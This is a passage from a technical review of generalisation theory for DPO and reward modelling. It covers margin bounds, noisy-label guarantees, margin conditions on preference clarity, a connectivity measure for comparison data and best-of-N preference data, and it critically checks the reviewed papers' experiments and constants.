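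The experiments used Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models scored the answers. No people compared preferences. In the main experiments, the score differences determined which preference was stronger, and training did not otherwise use the scores. The experiments paired preferences in two ways. Iterative sampling matched each preference with two weaker ones, so that all preferences were the stronger member equally often. Random sampling drew pairs at random, so strong preferences were the stronger member more often. With no ties, the strongest tenth would be the stronger member in 19% of the training examples and the weakest tenth in only 1%.

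The table compares these with plain DPO, a fixed margin of 1, margins taken from the score differences, and Wang and colleagues' scaled loss. Accuracy is measured on UltraFeedback's test pairs. The win rate is against plain DPO, as judged by UltraRM, a larger reward model. All figures are percentages except the RewardBench scores.

| Method | Accuracy, 3B | RewardBench, 3B | Win rate, 3B | Accuracy, 8B | RewardBench, 8B | Win rate, 8B |
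|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2 | 75.5 | – | 69 | 71.6 | – |
| Margin of 1 | 71.2 | 75.8 | 54.9 | 69 | 71.4 | 55 |
| Score margins | 71.9 | 77.5 | 61.3 | 70 | 73.7 | 59 |
| Scaled loss | 72.1 | 77.1 | 53.7 | 71 | 73.0 | 52 |
| Iterative sampling | 80.0 | 76.7 | 57.8 | 82 | 75.4 | 56 |
| Random sampling | 71.1 | 78.9 | 62.4 | 71 | 76.3 | 63 |

Iterative sampling leads on accuracy by about 8 points on the small model and 11 on the large one, yet its policies write worse answers than those from random sampling, whose accuracy is no better than average. This is partly because iterative sampling orders more of the weak preferences correctly but more of the strong ones wrongly. Chittepu and colleagues think that it fits noise in the weak preferences at the expense of the clear ones, which matter more for writing good answers. Its RewardBench scores on the 3B model are also uneven,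 at 12 points above plain DPO on chat and 6 below it on reasoning.

Random sampling's lead over score margins is less secure than it looks in the table. On the 3B model, the reported win-rate ranges overlap (62.4 ± 1.1 against 61.3 ± 1.2), and the 8B results have no ranges. UltraRM is also an imperfect judge, since it was trained on UltraFeedback and agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on only 69% of 512 prompts. AlpacaEval 2, a separate benchmark that corrects for answer length, gives somewhat firmer support. On that benchmark, random sampling won 14.2% of comparisons on the 3B model against 12.4% for score margins, and 14.6% against 11.2% on the 8B model.

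The method also trains on twice as many examples. To check whether that explained the gains, Chittepu and colleagues gave the 3B baselines a second pass over the data. The baselines' accuracy fell, and none reached a win rate above 59.5%. The case is weaker in the experiment with only 7,500 preferences, where score margins reached a win rate of 60% and random sampling reached 77%. But random sampling used four or eight comparisons per preference to reach 77%, and so many more training examples. With one comparison per preference, its win rate was 57%.

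They also had GPT-4.1-mini compare the preferences directly on a sample of 5,000, which is the closest test to how a developer would use the method. Random sampling again had the best win rate (62.2%, against 56.9% for score margins), but its accuracy of 63.0% was level with plain DPO's, and the methods scored nearly the same on RewardBench.

One result casts doubt on the idea that the gain in accuracy comes from knowing which preference is stronger. Chittepu and colleagues corrupted the comparisons of preference strength, flipping close calls more often than clear ones. At the highest noise level, even two preferences whose strengths differed by 4 points would have been put in the wrong order 44% of the time. Yet iterative sampling's accuracy rose with the noise, from 80.6% at the lowest level to 84.3% at the highest. They suggest that noise limits overfitting to weak preferences. That may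 be right, but nearly random comparisons still worked at least as well as accurate ones.

### Following the gaps through training

The margin bound does not depend on how training reached the model's weights. In *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, Im and Li (2024) instead track the reward gap of every training pair through a limited number of DPO steps, with no margin term in the loss, and ask which new pairs would end up with a positive gap.

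The bound relies on strong simplifying assumptions. Only the last layer of the language model is trained, in infinitely small steps, and each answer is a single token. The prompts express K values, such as risk aversion. Each value has one cluster of prompts that agree with it and one of prompts that oppose it, with Q training prompts per cluster, and every label is correct. In the model's internal representation, the clusters are Gaussian and the directions for different values are at right angles.

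Under these assumptions, each training pair j pulls on the gap of pair i with a force proportional to

σ(−rⱼ) × (overlap of the two pairs' answers) × (similarity of the two prompts),

where rⱼ is the current gap of pair j. A pair that the model already orders confidently pulls less. Pairs with no tokens in common don't affect each other, and pairs with the same winner and loser and similar prompts help each other. A new prompt from one of the clusters therefore gains mostly from its neighbours, and its gap grows much as theirs do.

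Training stops while all the gaps are still moderate, between 0.027 and 1.10 on the training pairs. At that point the error on new pairs is at most

2KQ² × e^(−Q/45).

This falls below 5% at about 880 prompts per cluster with ten values, and at about 995 with a hundred. Im and Li conclude that the data needed per value grow only logarithmically with the number of values.

That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the clusters' spread is at most 1/(32√Q), so a larger Q also requires tighter clusters. In the fuller version of the theorem, the exponent contains the spread, and Q appears only in the factor in front. For a given set of clusters, collecting more data therefore doesn't improve the error formula. The theorem also holds only with a certain probability. In Im and Li's example, with ten values and 875 prompts per cluster, the lower bound on that probability is far below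 zero, so the theorem as stated in the main text guarantees nothing there. For the bound to be positive, it would need at least 160,000 prompts per cluster, although the fuller version is less demanding.

The experiments support the theory's general predictions better than its constants. Im and Li used statements written to express or oppose various personas, and asked models whether they would say them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the remaining directions were nearly perpendicular after they subtracted what all the personas shared. Im and Li then trained all the layers of several models, a case the theory doesn't cover. With one, two, four and eight personas, the test error was 0, 0.8%, 3.6% and 5.6% for Mistral 7B, and 0, 2.7%, 9.8% and 18.3% for Qwen3 8B. Each test used a different random set of personas, so some of the increase could come from harder personas.

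A second paper by Im and Li, *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025), drops the assumption that labels are correct. It considers two clusters of prompts and flips each label with a fixed probability. If that probability is far enough below one half, the bound on the error doesn't depend on it. The required gap below one half shrinks roughly like √(log N / N) for N training pairs. The bound then depends on how tightly the prompts concentrate around their cluster's direction. When the clusters are harder to tell apart, overcoming the same noise takes much more data.

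The stopping point also limits what the 2024 result implies about the policy. With a gap of at most log 3, or 1.10, DPO can change the relative odds of two answers by a factor of at most 3^(1/β), which is 59,049 when β = 0.1. Whole answers often differ in probability by more than that. If the reference policy favours the rejected answer by a larger factor, the trained policy still favours it, even though the pair counts as correct under the theorem. Longer training would raise the limit only slowly, since *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the same logarithmic growth for DPO with clean labels as in the linear models above.

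Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, also point out that both answers can become less likely while their ratio moves in the right direction, so they don't treat accuracy as proof that a policy writes better answers. Their bound has no margin term. It compares DPO with the best accuracy the labels allow, so noisy labels alone don't make the bound useless. For example, if the average loss is within 0.005 of the lowest possible value, accuracy is within 10 percentage points of the best. They also separate errors that more data or a larger network can reduce from those that occur because no set of scores fits the preferences.

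### New pairs from the same source

The margin bound and Im and Li's bound both require new pairs to come from the comparison distribution. The proof of the margin bound uses this requirement in its second step, which replaces the average loss on new pairs with the average loss on the training pairs. In Im and Li's theorem, a new prompt has to fall into one of the clusters that the model trained on. Im and Li state this restriction and leave other cases to future work.

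Chittepu and colleagues are less careful about it. They use their bound to explain why random sampling beats iterative sampling on RewardBench, on AlpacaEval and in win rates. Random sampling uses fewer weak preferences, so it has fewer small margins and a smaller complexity term. But the theorem doesn't cover these three tests, because they all use pairs or answers unlike the training data. On UltraFeedback's test pairs, which are the closest to what it does cover, iterative sampling scores higher, with 80.0% against 71.1% for random sampling. A guarantee for changed data requires an additional method, such as the reweighting of training pairs in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A larger margin isn't enough, because the margin is a condition on the training pairs, which don't include the policy's new answers.

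## What clear-cut preferences add to the guarantees

Developers can set the margin term but not how clearly people prefer one answer to another. In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) work out how much a reward model gains when those preferences are clear. They train the model by ordinary maximum likelihood, with no margin term. They bound the regret of a greedy policy rather than count misordered pairs. The greedy policy gives each prompt the answer with the highest learned reward.

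### The margin condition

Take the answer with the highest true reward for each prompt and compare it with any other answer. Luo and colleagues assume that, for every t between 0 and 1/2,

share of prompts on which the best answer wins with probability at most 1/2 + t ≤ c × t^(α/(1 − α)).

Here c is a constant and α, between 0 and 1, measures how rare close calls are. Near α = 0, the condition barely limits close calls. At α = 0.5, halving t halves the share of close calls that the condition allows, and at α = 0.9 it cuts that share by a factor of 512. In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, the best answer's chance of winning is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, which gives α = 0.5 and c = 2. If the best answer never wins less than 60% of the time, the condition holds for every α below 1, provided c is large enough. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the condition also limits how often the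 true reward gap between the best answer and the runner-up is small, with the same exponent.

The condition comes from research on classification, where *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007) proves a limit on it. Suppose there are two answers, A and B, and the true gap between them changes smoothly from prompt to prompt. Between a prompt where A is better and one where B is better, there must be prompts where they tie. If the range of prompts has no empty or sparse regions, the share of near-ties can't shrink faster than in proportion to t, so α can't exceed 0.5. A higher α requires an empty or sparse region between the prompts that favour A and those that favour B. That is plausible for questions with one correct answer, but less so for matters of tone or length.

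Luo and colleagues say that developers can verify the condition from estimated winning probabilities, but this would be hard in practice. Telling a 55% preference from an even split with reasonable confidence takes about 400 labels on a single pair, and α depends on what happens as t approaches zero, where preferences are even closer to 50%.

### From reward error to regret

A small error in the learned reward rarely changes the greedy policy's choice when the best answer's true reward is much higher than the runner-up's. If that gap is 2 and each answer's learned reward is off by at most 0.4, the gap in learned reward is still at least 1.2, so the policy picks the same answer.

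To turn this into a bound, let E be the squared error of the learned rewards, summed over all the answers to a prompt and averaged over prompts. (The rewards for each prompt are first shifted to sum to zero.) Pick a threshold h. A mistake that costs at most h can happen only where the runner-up is within h of the best answer, and the margin condition makes such prompts rare. A mistake that costs more than h requires errors that add up to more than h, and the share of prompts with errors that large is at most proportional to E/h². Together,

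regret ≤ c′ × h^(1/(1 − α)) + C × E/h²,

where c′ and C are constants. The best choice of h gives a regret of at most a constant times E^(1/(3 − 2α)). Without the margin condition, the first term is just h and the bound becomes E^(1/3).

The table shows these bounds for E = 0.01, without constants, next to those that follow from Audibert and Tsybakov's inequalities for two classes.

| α | Luo and colleagues' power of E | Regret | Audibert and Tsybakov's power of E | Regret |
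|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1/3 | 0.22 | 1/2 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.10 | 2/3 | 0.05 |
| Near 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

Luo and colleagues' bound is looser because their proof treats every mistake on a clear-cut prompt as losing the full range of the reward. The loss can't be larger than the reward model's errors that caused the mistake, and using this limit gives the tighter powers for any fixed number of answers, not only two. The margin condition still helps, but by a factor of 10 in this example rather than 22.

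The constant in the bound also matters, and it depends on the size of the gap. With two answers and a true gap of at least g on every prompt, the policy picks the wrong answer on at most 2E/g² of prompts. For E = 0.01, that is 0.5% if g = 2, but 12% if g = 0.41, where the better answer wins 60% of the time. The constant in Luo and colleagues' theorem gets smaller as c grows, which would mean that a weaker condition gives a better bound. This looks like an algebra mistake, and it doesn't affect the exponent.

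Clear-cut preferences also bound how often the policy's choice differs from the best answer. This bound raises E to the power α/(3 − 2α), which for E = 0.01 gives 0.32 at α = 0.5 and 0.01 near α = 1. At α = 0.5, the policy could therefore miss the best answer on about a third of prompts with a regret of only about 0.10, because most of the answers it chose instead would be nearly as good.

All of this holds however developers obtained the reward estimate, whether from preferences or other data. *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same kind of condition for greedy policies learned from recorded decisions, and finds that regret shrinks faster than the error in the estimated values.

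### How much data a deep network needs

Luo and colleagues then bound E for a fully connected network trained on N comparisons. Let D be the number of input dimensions and s the smoothness of the true reward, where s = 2 means roughly that its first and second derivatives are bounded. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret bound shrinks like

N^(−s / ((D + 2s)(3 − 2α))).

Halving it therefore takes 2^((D/s + 2)(3 − 2α)) times as much data. With D = 10 and s = 2, that is 2²¹ (about 2.1 million) times as much when α is near 0, 2¹⁴ (16,384) at α = 0.5, and 2⁷ (128) near α = 1.

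The first figure reflects the proof more than it reflects preference data. For two answers, choosing the better one is ordinary classification, and Audibert and Tsybakov give the best possible rates. With the same D and s, halving the regret takes 128 times as much data without a margin condition, and about 11 times as much at α = 0.5 if prompts are spread over their range without thin regions. If the best answer's chance of winning stays a fixed distance from one half, the regret can fall exponentially with N. Their methods fit local polynomials, not neural networks, so these rates don't automatically hold for reward models, but they suggest that a better analysis could remove much of the 2²¹.

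A better analysis wouldn't make the rate useful for language models, though. A language model typically represents text with thousands of numbers. With D = 4,096 and s = 2, halving Luo and colleagues' bound takes 2²⁰⁵⁰ times as much data even when α is near 1, where clear preferences reduce the exponent to a third of its value near α = 0. The theorem could be useful only if the true reward depended on a few features of the text or were extremely smooth. The success of reward models trained on thousands of comparisons suggests that something like this is true, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

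Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) prove a related bound in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. It bounds the error in predicted preference probabilities for networks that take a text's embedding (a list of numbers representing it) as input. Its rate also worsens as the embedding gets longer.

### Simulations with two answers

Luo and colleagues tested their ideas on artificial data. Each prompt was a random point with 10 coordinates and had the same two answers, whose true rewards were equal and opposite. One reward was 2 sin(4u), where u was a randomly weighted sum of the sines of the coordinates, so the true rewards never differed by more than 4. Labels came from the Bradley–Terry model, under which the better answer wins at most 98% of the time within that limit, and from a similar model based on the normal distribution, under which it can win almost every time.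 Each run used 16,384 comparisons for training, 8,192 for validation and 16,384 for testing.

In the first experiment, they varied the network from 4 to 4,096 units wide and from 3 to 13 layers deep, and ran each configuration 50 times. Regret fell as the networks grew and rose again once they became too large, but a broad range of sizes came close to the minimum. None of these networks resembled the one in the theorem, whose formulas give about a million units per layer and 48,384 layers for 10 dimensions, s = 2 and 16,384 comparisons.

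In the second experiment, Luo and colleagues used a network 64 units wide and 4 layers deep. For between 10% and 80% of the training and validation comparisons, they replaced the probability behind each label with a random value between 0.4 and 0.6, then measured regret on clean test data. Regret rose and varied more from run to run as the share of corrupted comparisons grew. They found the same pattern with two other reward functions.

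This shows that near-random labels hurt performance, but it doesn't test how the margin condition affects regret. The true rewards of the test prompts were the same at every noise level, so a given reward error was just as likely to change the policy's choice. The noise changed the reward error instead. With 80% of comparisons corrupted, the labels favour the better answer only a fifth as much as before, so it takes at least 25 times as many comparisons to measure that preference equally well. A direct test would keep the reward error fixed and vary how many prompts have a small gap in true reward.

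The same distinction limits what developers can gain from cleaning their data. Luo and colleagues suggest that filtering out ambiguous pairs may be necessary. Filtering can remove noisy labels, but users will still send ambiguous prompts, and filtering does not widen the true gaps on those prompts. If the filtered data satisfy the condition with a high α, the faster rate applies only to prompts like those left in the data.

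### What one-sided comparisons don't reveal

When almost everyone prefers the same answer, a single label is very likely to give the right order. But it gives little information about the size of the gap between the two answers, because a true gap of 5 and a true gap of 7 both produce near-unanimous labels. The Fisher information about the gap from one Bradley–Terry comparison is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the better answer wins. With n labels on the same pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(n p(1 − p)).

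| True gap | Chance that one label gives the right order | Information per label | Labels for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 38 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 602 |

At a gap of 5, there is a 51% chance that 100 labels all agree, in which case the best-fitting gap is infinite.

This drop in information also affects Luo and colleagues' bound on E, which contains the largest possible loss divided by the smallest information over the range of gaps. When the largest gap rises from 1 to 5, this ratio rises from 6.7 to about 750. So although wider true gaps make the policy's choice less sensitive to reward errors, they also weaken the guarantee that those errors are small.

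*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies online RLHF, in which people label new answers from the policy as it trains. All earlier guarantees for this setting required an amount of data that grew exponentially with the range of the rewards, a well-known problem that the paper traces to the same cause. The error in a reward gap is roughly the error in the predicted preference probability divided by the slope of the sigmoid, which is again p(1 − p). If the predicted probability is off by up to half a percentage point, the estimate of a true gap of 1 falls between 0.97 and 1.03, while the estimate of a true gap of 5 falls anywhere from 4.4 to 6.4. In the worst case, dividing by the slope multiplies the error by a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

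The problem is worst when developers compare strong answers with a weak one. Suppose A's reward is 5 higher than C's, and B's is 6 higher than C's. People then prefer A to C 99.3% of the time and B to C 99.8% of the time. Showing with reasonable confidence that B is better than A would take about 2,000 labels on each of these pairs, but only about 15 labels if A and B were compared directly. Chen and colleagues therefore criticise methods that always draw the second answer from the reference policy. Once the trained policy has improved, its answers win almost every comparison, and the labels provide little information about how to improve it further. Their algorithm periodically switches to a more recent policy as the source of the second answer, and they prove that the amount of data it needs grows only polynomially with the reward range.

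Very close pairs aren't always the best ones to label. In a linear model, the information a comparison gives about the weights also depends on how much the two answers' features differ. Suppose there is a single weight to learn and developers can choose how different the answers are. Similar answers have a reward gap near zero and reveal little about the weight. The most informative comparison has a true gap of about 2.4, where 92% of people agree, and a comparison with a gap of 5 is only 38% as informative as that. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025), which uses Fisher information to choose which pairs people should label, similarly recommends pairs with moderate reward differences that also cover a wide range of answers.

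### A fixed list of answers

Luo and colleagues' theorem assumes a finite list of answers, the same for every prompt, with enough comparisons between them. But a language model can write an astronomical number of different answers, and the bound on E grows at least with the square root of the number of answers. Sun and colleagues point out that preference data are sparse compared with the data from a contest between chatbots. One public ranking used 1.7 million comparisons of 130 chatbots, with each chatbot appearing in over 26,000 on average. In reward modelling, each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so the model has to infer that answer's reward from similar answers.

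The theorem also covers only the greedy policy, which depends only on the order of the learned rewards. A policy trained with a KL penalty depends on the size of the gaps between rewards as well, so correct ranking isn't enough for it, although Sun and colleagues argue from the greedy case that a reward model needs nothing more. Clear preferences protect such a policy less, because large gaps are the hardest to estimate from the labels.

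The most demanding assumption is in the definition of E, which counts errors on every answer equally, however rarely it appears in the data. In the earlier example, the three answers have true rewards of 1, 0 and −3, and the reward model gives the rare answer C a score of 6. The squared error is only 0.32 when weighted by how often each pair appears in the comparisons, but E is 54, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the greedy policy, which always picks C. To keep E small, Luo and colleagues have to assume that the comparisons connect all the answers well, and clear preferences alone don't ensure that.

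## Why large gaps are not enough when comparisons are poorly connected

Luo and colleagues assume that comparisons are well connected. Pukdee and colleagues quantify this connectivity and prove a bound on pairwise accuracy that depends on both connectivity and the true gaps. They also work out what a reward model learns when no set of scores fits the preferences, and this too depends on which pairs people compared.

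### What training recovers when Bradley–Terry fails

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives two reasons why real preferences violate the Bradley–Terry model. Preferences can be circular because different qualities decide different comparisons, and they can also differ between annotators. Disagreement among annotators can violate the model even when no preferences are circular. Suppose half of the annotators prefer A to B by a reward difference of 3 and B to C by 3, while the other half have no preference among the three. Overall, 73% choose A over B and 73% choose B over C. Under Bradley–Terry, those shares imply that 88% would choose A over C, but only 75% do.

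In such cases, training finds the Bradley–Terry model with the smallest KL divergence from people's preferences, averaged over the compared pairs. If the model can give each answer any score, it predicts the correct total number of wins for every answer, but it may be wrong about every individual pair. For example, suppose 70% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. If all three pairs are equally common, each answer wins half its comparisons, so all three get the same score. If the A–C pair is only a tenth as common as the other two, the best fit puts A 0.63 above B and B 0.63 above C. The model then predicts that 78% prefer A to C, although 70% actually prefer C to A.

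*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a related result for preferences that are close to even. In that case, the fitted rewards are approximately a least-squares fit to the log-odds of people's choices, with each pair weighted by how often people compare it. In one example, the fit ranks B above A even though people would consider A the best answer after deliberation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that pooling comparisons from many people doesn't recover a neutral human preference, because the sampling scheme and the loss affect how the model combines their views.

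Pukdee and colleagues tested the closest-fit result on artificial data. They started from preferences that a Bradley–Terry model fits exactly, then added small circles that left each answer's total wins unchanged. With 131,072 comparisons, training came close to the same rewards in both cases, with a typical error of 0.10 on the original preferences and 0.07 on the altered ones. The predicted preference probabilities were off by 2.8 percentage points on average for the original preferences and 6.6 for the altered ones. More data can't remove the error caused by the circles.

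Developers can also make the Bradley–Terry model hold by drawing the chosen and rejected answers to each prompt independently from two sources. The best-fitting reward of an answer is then the log of the ratio between its probabilities under the two sources. An answer three times as likely to come from the "good" source as from the "bad" one gets a reward of log 3, or about 1.1, regardless of how people would rate it. If developers write the chosen answer by editing the rejected one, the two are no longer independent, and the Bradley–Terry model may fit poorly.

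### Measuring connectivity

Suppose people compare answers from two language models, X and Y, but both answers in a pair always come from the same model. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer from X doesn't change any reward gap in the data, so the comparisons can't determine the offset between the two groups. A reward model could order every held-out same-model pair correctly and still put the worst answer from X above the best one from Y. If half the test pairs mix the two groups, its accuracy could be as low as 50%, however large the true gaps are. A neural network might get the offset right by relying on features that both groups share, but these comparisons can't be used to check it.

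Connectivity measures how close the data come to this situation. Let f and g be any two reward models that training could produce. Then

connectivity = the smallest possible value, over all f and g, of E[(gap under f − gap under g)²] / Var(f − g).

The numerator is an average over the labelled pairs. The denominator is the variance of f − g over the test answers to a prompt, averaged over prompts. Low connectivity means that two reward models can nearly agree on the labelled pairs and still disagree widely on the test answers. In the example, no comparison mixes the groups, so the numerator is zero for two models that differ only by an offset c between the groups, and the connectivity is zero. If 1% of the comparisons mixed the groups, the numerator for these models would be 0.01c². With half the test answers in each group, the denominator would be c²/4, so the connectivity would be at most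 0.04.

With one prompt and a separate free score for each answer, connectivity depends only on which answers people compare and how often. For 16 answers that are equally likely in the test, comparing all pairs equally often gives a connectivity of 2.13, and comparing one answer with each of the others gives 1.07. Arranging the answers in a line and comparing only neighbours gives 0.04, because errors add up along as many as 15 steps.

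For a linear reward model, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of

Σ_Q^(−1/2) Σ_P Σ_Q^(−1/2).

Here Σ_P is the average of ddᵀ over the labelled pairs, where d is the difference in features, and Σ_Q is the covariance of the test answers' features, centred for each prompt. The smallest eigenvalue belongs to the combination of features that varies least in the labelled pairs relative to the test answers. Suppose length and factual accuracy are uncorrelated in the test answers and each has a variance of 1. Suppose also that their differences within labelled pairs are uncorrelated, and that the average squared difference is 1 for length but 0.01 for factual accuracy. The connectivity is then 0.01, and the labels give a poor estimate of the weight on factual accuracy.

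A connectivity value applies to one test distribution, so it would have to be recalculated as a policy in training moves to new answers.

### Combining gaps and connectivity in one bound

The proof uses a threshold, much as Luo and colleagues' does. For any k, a reward model can misorder a pair only if the true gap is below k or the error in the reward gap is at least k, and the share of pairs with an error that large is at most the average squared error divided by k². Training controls the squared error on the labelled pairs, and dividing by the connectivity turns that into a limit for the test pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, this gives

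pairwise accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a true gap of at least k) − D × complexity / (k² × connectivity).

D is a constant. The complexity combines the Rademacher complexity of the reward gaps with a confidence term. It typically shrinks with more data at the same rate as in the margin bound, so if connectivity halves, it takes about four times as much data to compensate. The bound holds for every positive k, so the strongest guarantee comes from the k that gives the highest value.

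Suppose D × complexity is 0.01, and 90% of test pairs have a true gap of at least 0.5, 70% at least 1, and 40% at least 2. The table shows the guaranteed accuracy.

| Connectivity | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 69% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 60% | 38% |
| 0.01 | None | None | 15% |

With a connectivity of 0.01, doubling every true gap raises the best of these guarantees from 15% to 45%, which is still worse than guessing. At zero connectivity, no true gap is large enough to give a guarantee. Good connectivity alone isn't enough either. If every true gap were below 0.05, the first term would be zero for any k above 0.05, and the second term would be at least 4 for smaller values of k, even with a connectivity of 1.

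The example makes large gaps look more helpful than they are, because it keeps the complexity fixed. In the theorem, the complexity grows quickly with the range of the rewards, since one-sided labels contain little information about the size of a gap.

The theorem also assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the reward model can represent the true reward. A more general version drops the second assumption and adds an error term for poor fit, which it also divides by the connectivity. Poor connectivity can therefore magnify the error from poor fit as well as sampling noise.

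### Experiments with known rewards

To test the bound, Pukdee and colleagues created 16 random items that served as both prompts and answers. A small neural network set the true rewards, all between −1 and 1, and the researchers trained another network of the same design on comparisons. They weighted all answers equally when measuring accuracy.

One experiment replaced the true rewards with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which made the smallest gap as large as possible. This improved accuracy considerably when data were scarce, especially on the pairs whose original gaps were smallest, but the advantage shrank with more data. Even the widened gaps were small, since neighbouring answers differed by only 0.125, which corresponds to a 53% preference for the higher-reward answer.

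Pukdee and colleagues also kept the rewards fixed and varied how often high-scoring answers appeared as the rejected answer, from "easy negatives" with low rewards to "hard negatives" with high ones. Connectivity was highest, at 3.97, when the rejected answers were slightly easier than a uniform draw. It fell to about 0.03 at the easy extreme and 0.006 at the hard one. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. They point out that connectivity describes the worst case, and the true reward may be easier to learn than that.

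To keep the true rewards fixed in this experiment, however, the chosen answers had to shift in the same direction as the rejected ones. With the easiest negatives, nearly all comparisons were therefore between two bad answers rather than a strong one and a weak one, and with the hardest negatives, nearly all were between two good answers. At both extremes, as with the two separate groups of answers, the data hardly ever link the top of the ranking to the bottom.

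In a third experiment, they chose the distribution of rejected answers to maximise connectivity. Compared with uniform sampling, this raised connectivity at every reward scale they tried, but it improved accuracy only when the rewards, and so the gaps, were large. The method needs the true rewards to construct the data, so developers can't use it directly.

### Four preference datasets

For the test on real data, Pukdee and colleagues used 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus on safety, SHP comes from votes on Reddit, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. They kept Llama 3.1 8B Instruct frozen and trained only a linear layer on its internal representation of each answer. They tested all four reward models on UltraFeedback pairs, which they had relabelled with a stronger reward model from the Skywork series.

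| Training data | Average learned gap | Connectivity to the test pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 0.00033 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.00009 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 0.00151 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 0.00090 | 82.2% |

Pukdee and colleagues read the table as support for their theory. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF have large gaps but low connectivity, and both do worse than SHP. SHP has the highest connectivity but does worse than UltraFeedback, which has larger gaps.

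The table shows learned reward gaps, but the theorem is about true gaps. A true gap of 10.8 would mean that only about one labeller in 47,000 disagreed, which isn't plausible for human preferences. All four models were also tested on the same pairs with the same labels. If the Skywork scores are the true rewards, the true gaps are identical in every row and can't explain why UltraFeedback beats SHP. A simpler explanation is that UltraFeedback's training pairs come from the same source as the test pairs, and that similar qualities are preferred in both.

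Ranking the datasets by connectivity separates the two with higher accuracy from the two with lower accuracy, but reverses the order within each pair. With four datasets, a random ordering would match the accuracies at least this well about 21% of the time. The datasets also differ in their prompts and in how they were labelled, and either could affect accuracy regardless of connectivity.

The connectivity values are also puzzling. This test used a version of connectivity that equals 1 when the training and test distributions are the same, yet UltraFeedback's connectivity to its own test pairs is 0.0009, lower than SHP's. Some of this could be sampling error, because the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix with thousands of rows is hard to estimate from 10,000 pairs, but Pukdee and colleagues don't explain the difference.

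The theorem guarantees nothing at 0.0009. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and δ = 0.05, the confidence term alone subtracts more than 100 from a share that can't exceed 1, even when D = 1 and k = 2, the largest possible gap. The actual accuracy was 82%, so a typical result can be far from the worst case.

Connectivity is easy to compute for a linear layer. A network that can represent every linear reward model can't have higher connectivity on the same data, so if the linear layer's connectivity is low, the network's is too. But the experiment doesn't show whether connectivity predicts the accuracy of a fully trained network.

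### Choosing the best of N answers

Developers often create comparisons by sampling N answers from a language model, having a judge pick the best, and pairing it with either the worst answer or a random one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out what a reward model learns from such pairs, assuming the judge never makes mistakes.

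They start with a simplified version in which the rejected answer is a separate draw from the same model, so the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. Let F(y) be the share of the model's answers that are no better than y. They show that the gap between two answers grows linearly with N, at a rate of log(F(y₁)/F(y₂)). When no single answer is common, the gap is close to

(N − 1) × log(F(y₁) / F(y₂)).

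| Answers compared | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90th and 50th percentiles | 0.59 | 1.76 | 8.8 |
| 99th and 90th percentiles | 0.10 | 0.29 | 1.4 |

The gaps depend only on the answers' ranks and on N, so they don't measure how strongly anyone prefers one answer to another. They still affect the policy. If the reference policy is the sampled model and β = 1, the best policy for this reward gives each answer the same probability as best-of-N sampling does. With N = 4 and β = 0.1, it behaves like best-of-31 sampling.

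In the versions developers use, the chosen answer is always better than the rejected one, so no finite gap minimises the loss. If the rewards are bounded, the fitted rewards approach those of the simplified version as N grows, or those of a similar version in which the worst answer is drawn independently.

The main drawback of a larger N is that the comparisons become poorly connected. As N grows, the chosen answer is more often the best one available. When the rejected answers are random, most comparisons then link that one answer to the others. When the rejected answer is the worst, most comparisons link only the best and worst answers, leaving the order of those in between poorly determined.

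Pukdee and colleagues describe the loss of connectivity with random rejected answers as exponential, but their theorem doesn't prove this. Its lower bound on connectivity shrinks exponentially with N, but its upper bound contains a term that doesn't shrink. With 16 equally likely answers and free scores, switching from all pairs to only pairs containing the best answer would reduce connectivity only from 2.13 to 1.07. The growing gaps are probably part of the problem too. The accuracy bound holds the reward range fixed, but that range has to grow with N to fit the gaps, which makes the labels very one-sided.

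On artificial data, larger values of N gave better accuracy when there were few comparisons. With 8,192 or more comparisons, N = 2 did at least as well as any larger N, and with 131,072 it beat N = 8 by up to 10 points. On UltraFeedback prompts, a larger N also helped when there were few comparisons, but with more comparisons N = 2 matched the larger values without beating them. There, 8,192 pairs with N = 2 gave the same accuracy as 2,048 pairs with N = 16 and needed half as many generated answers.

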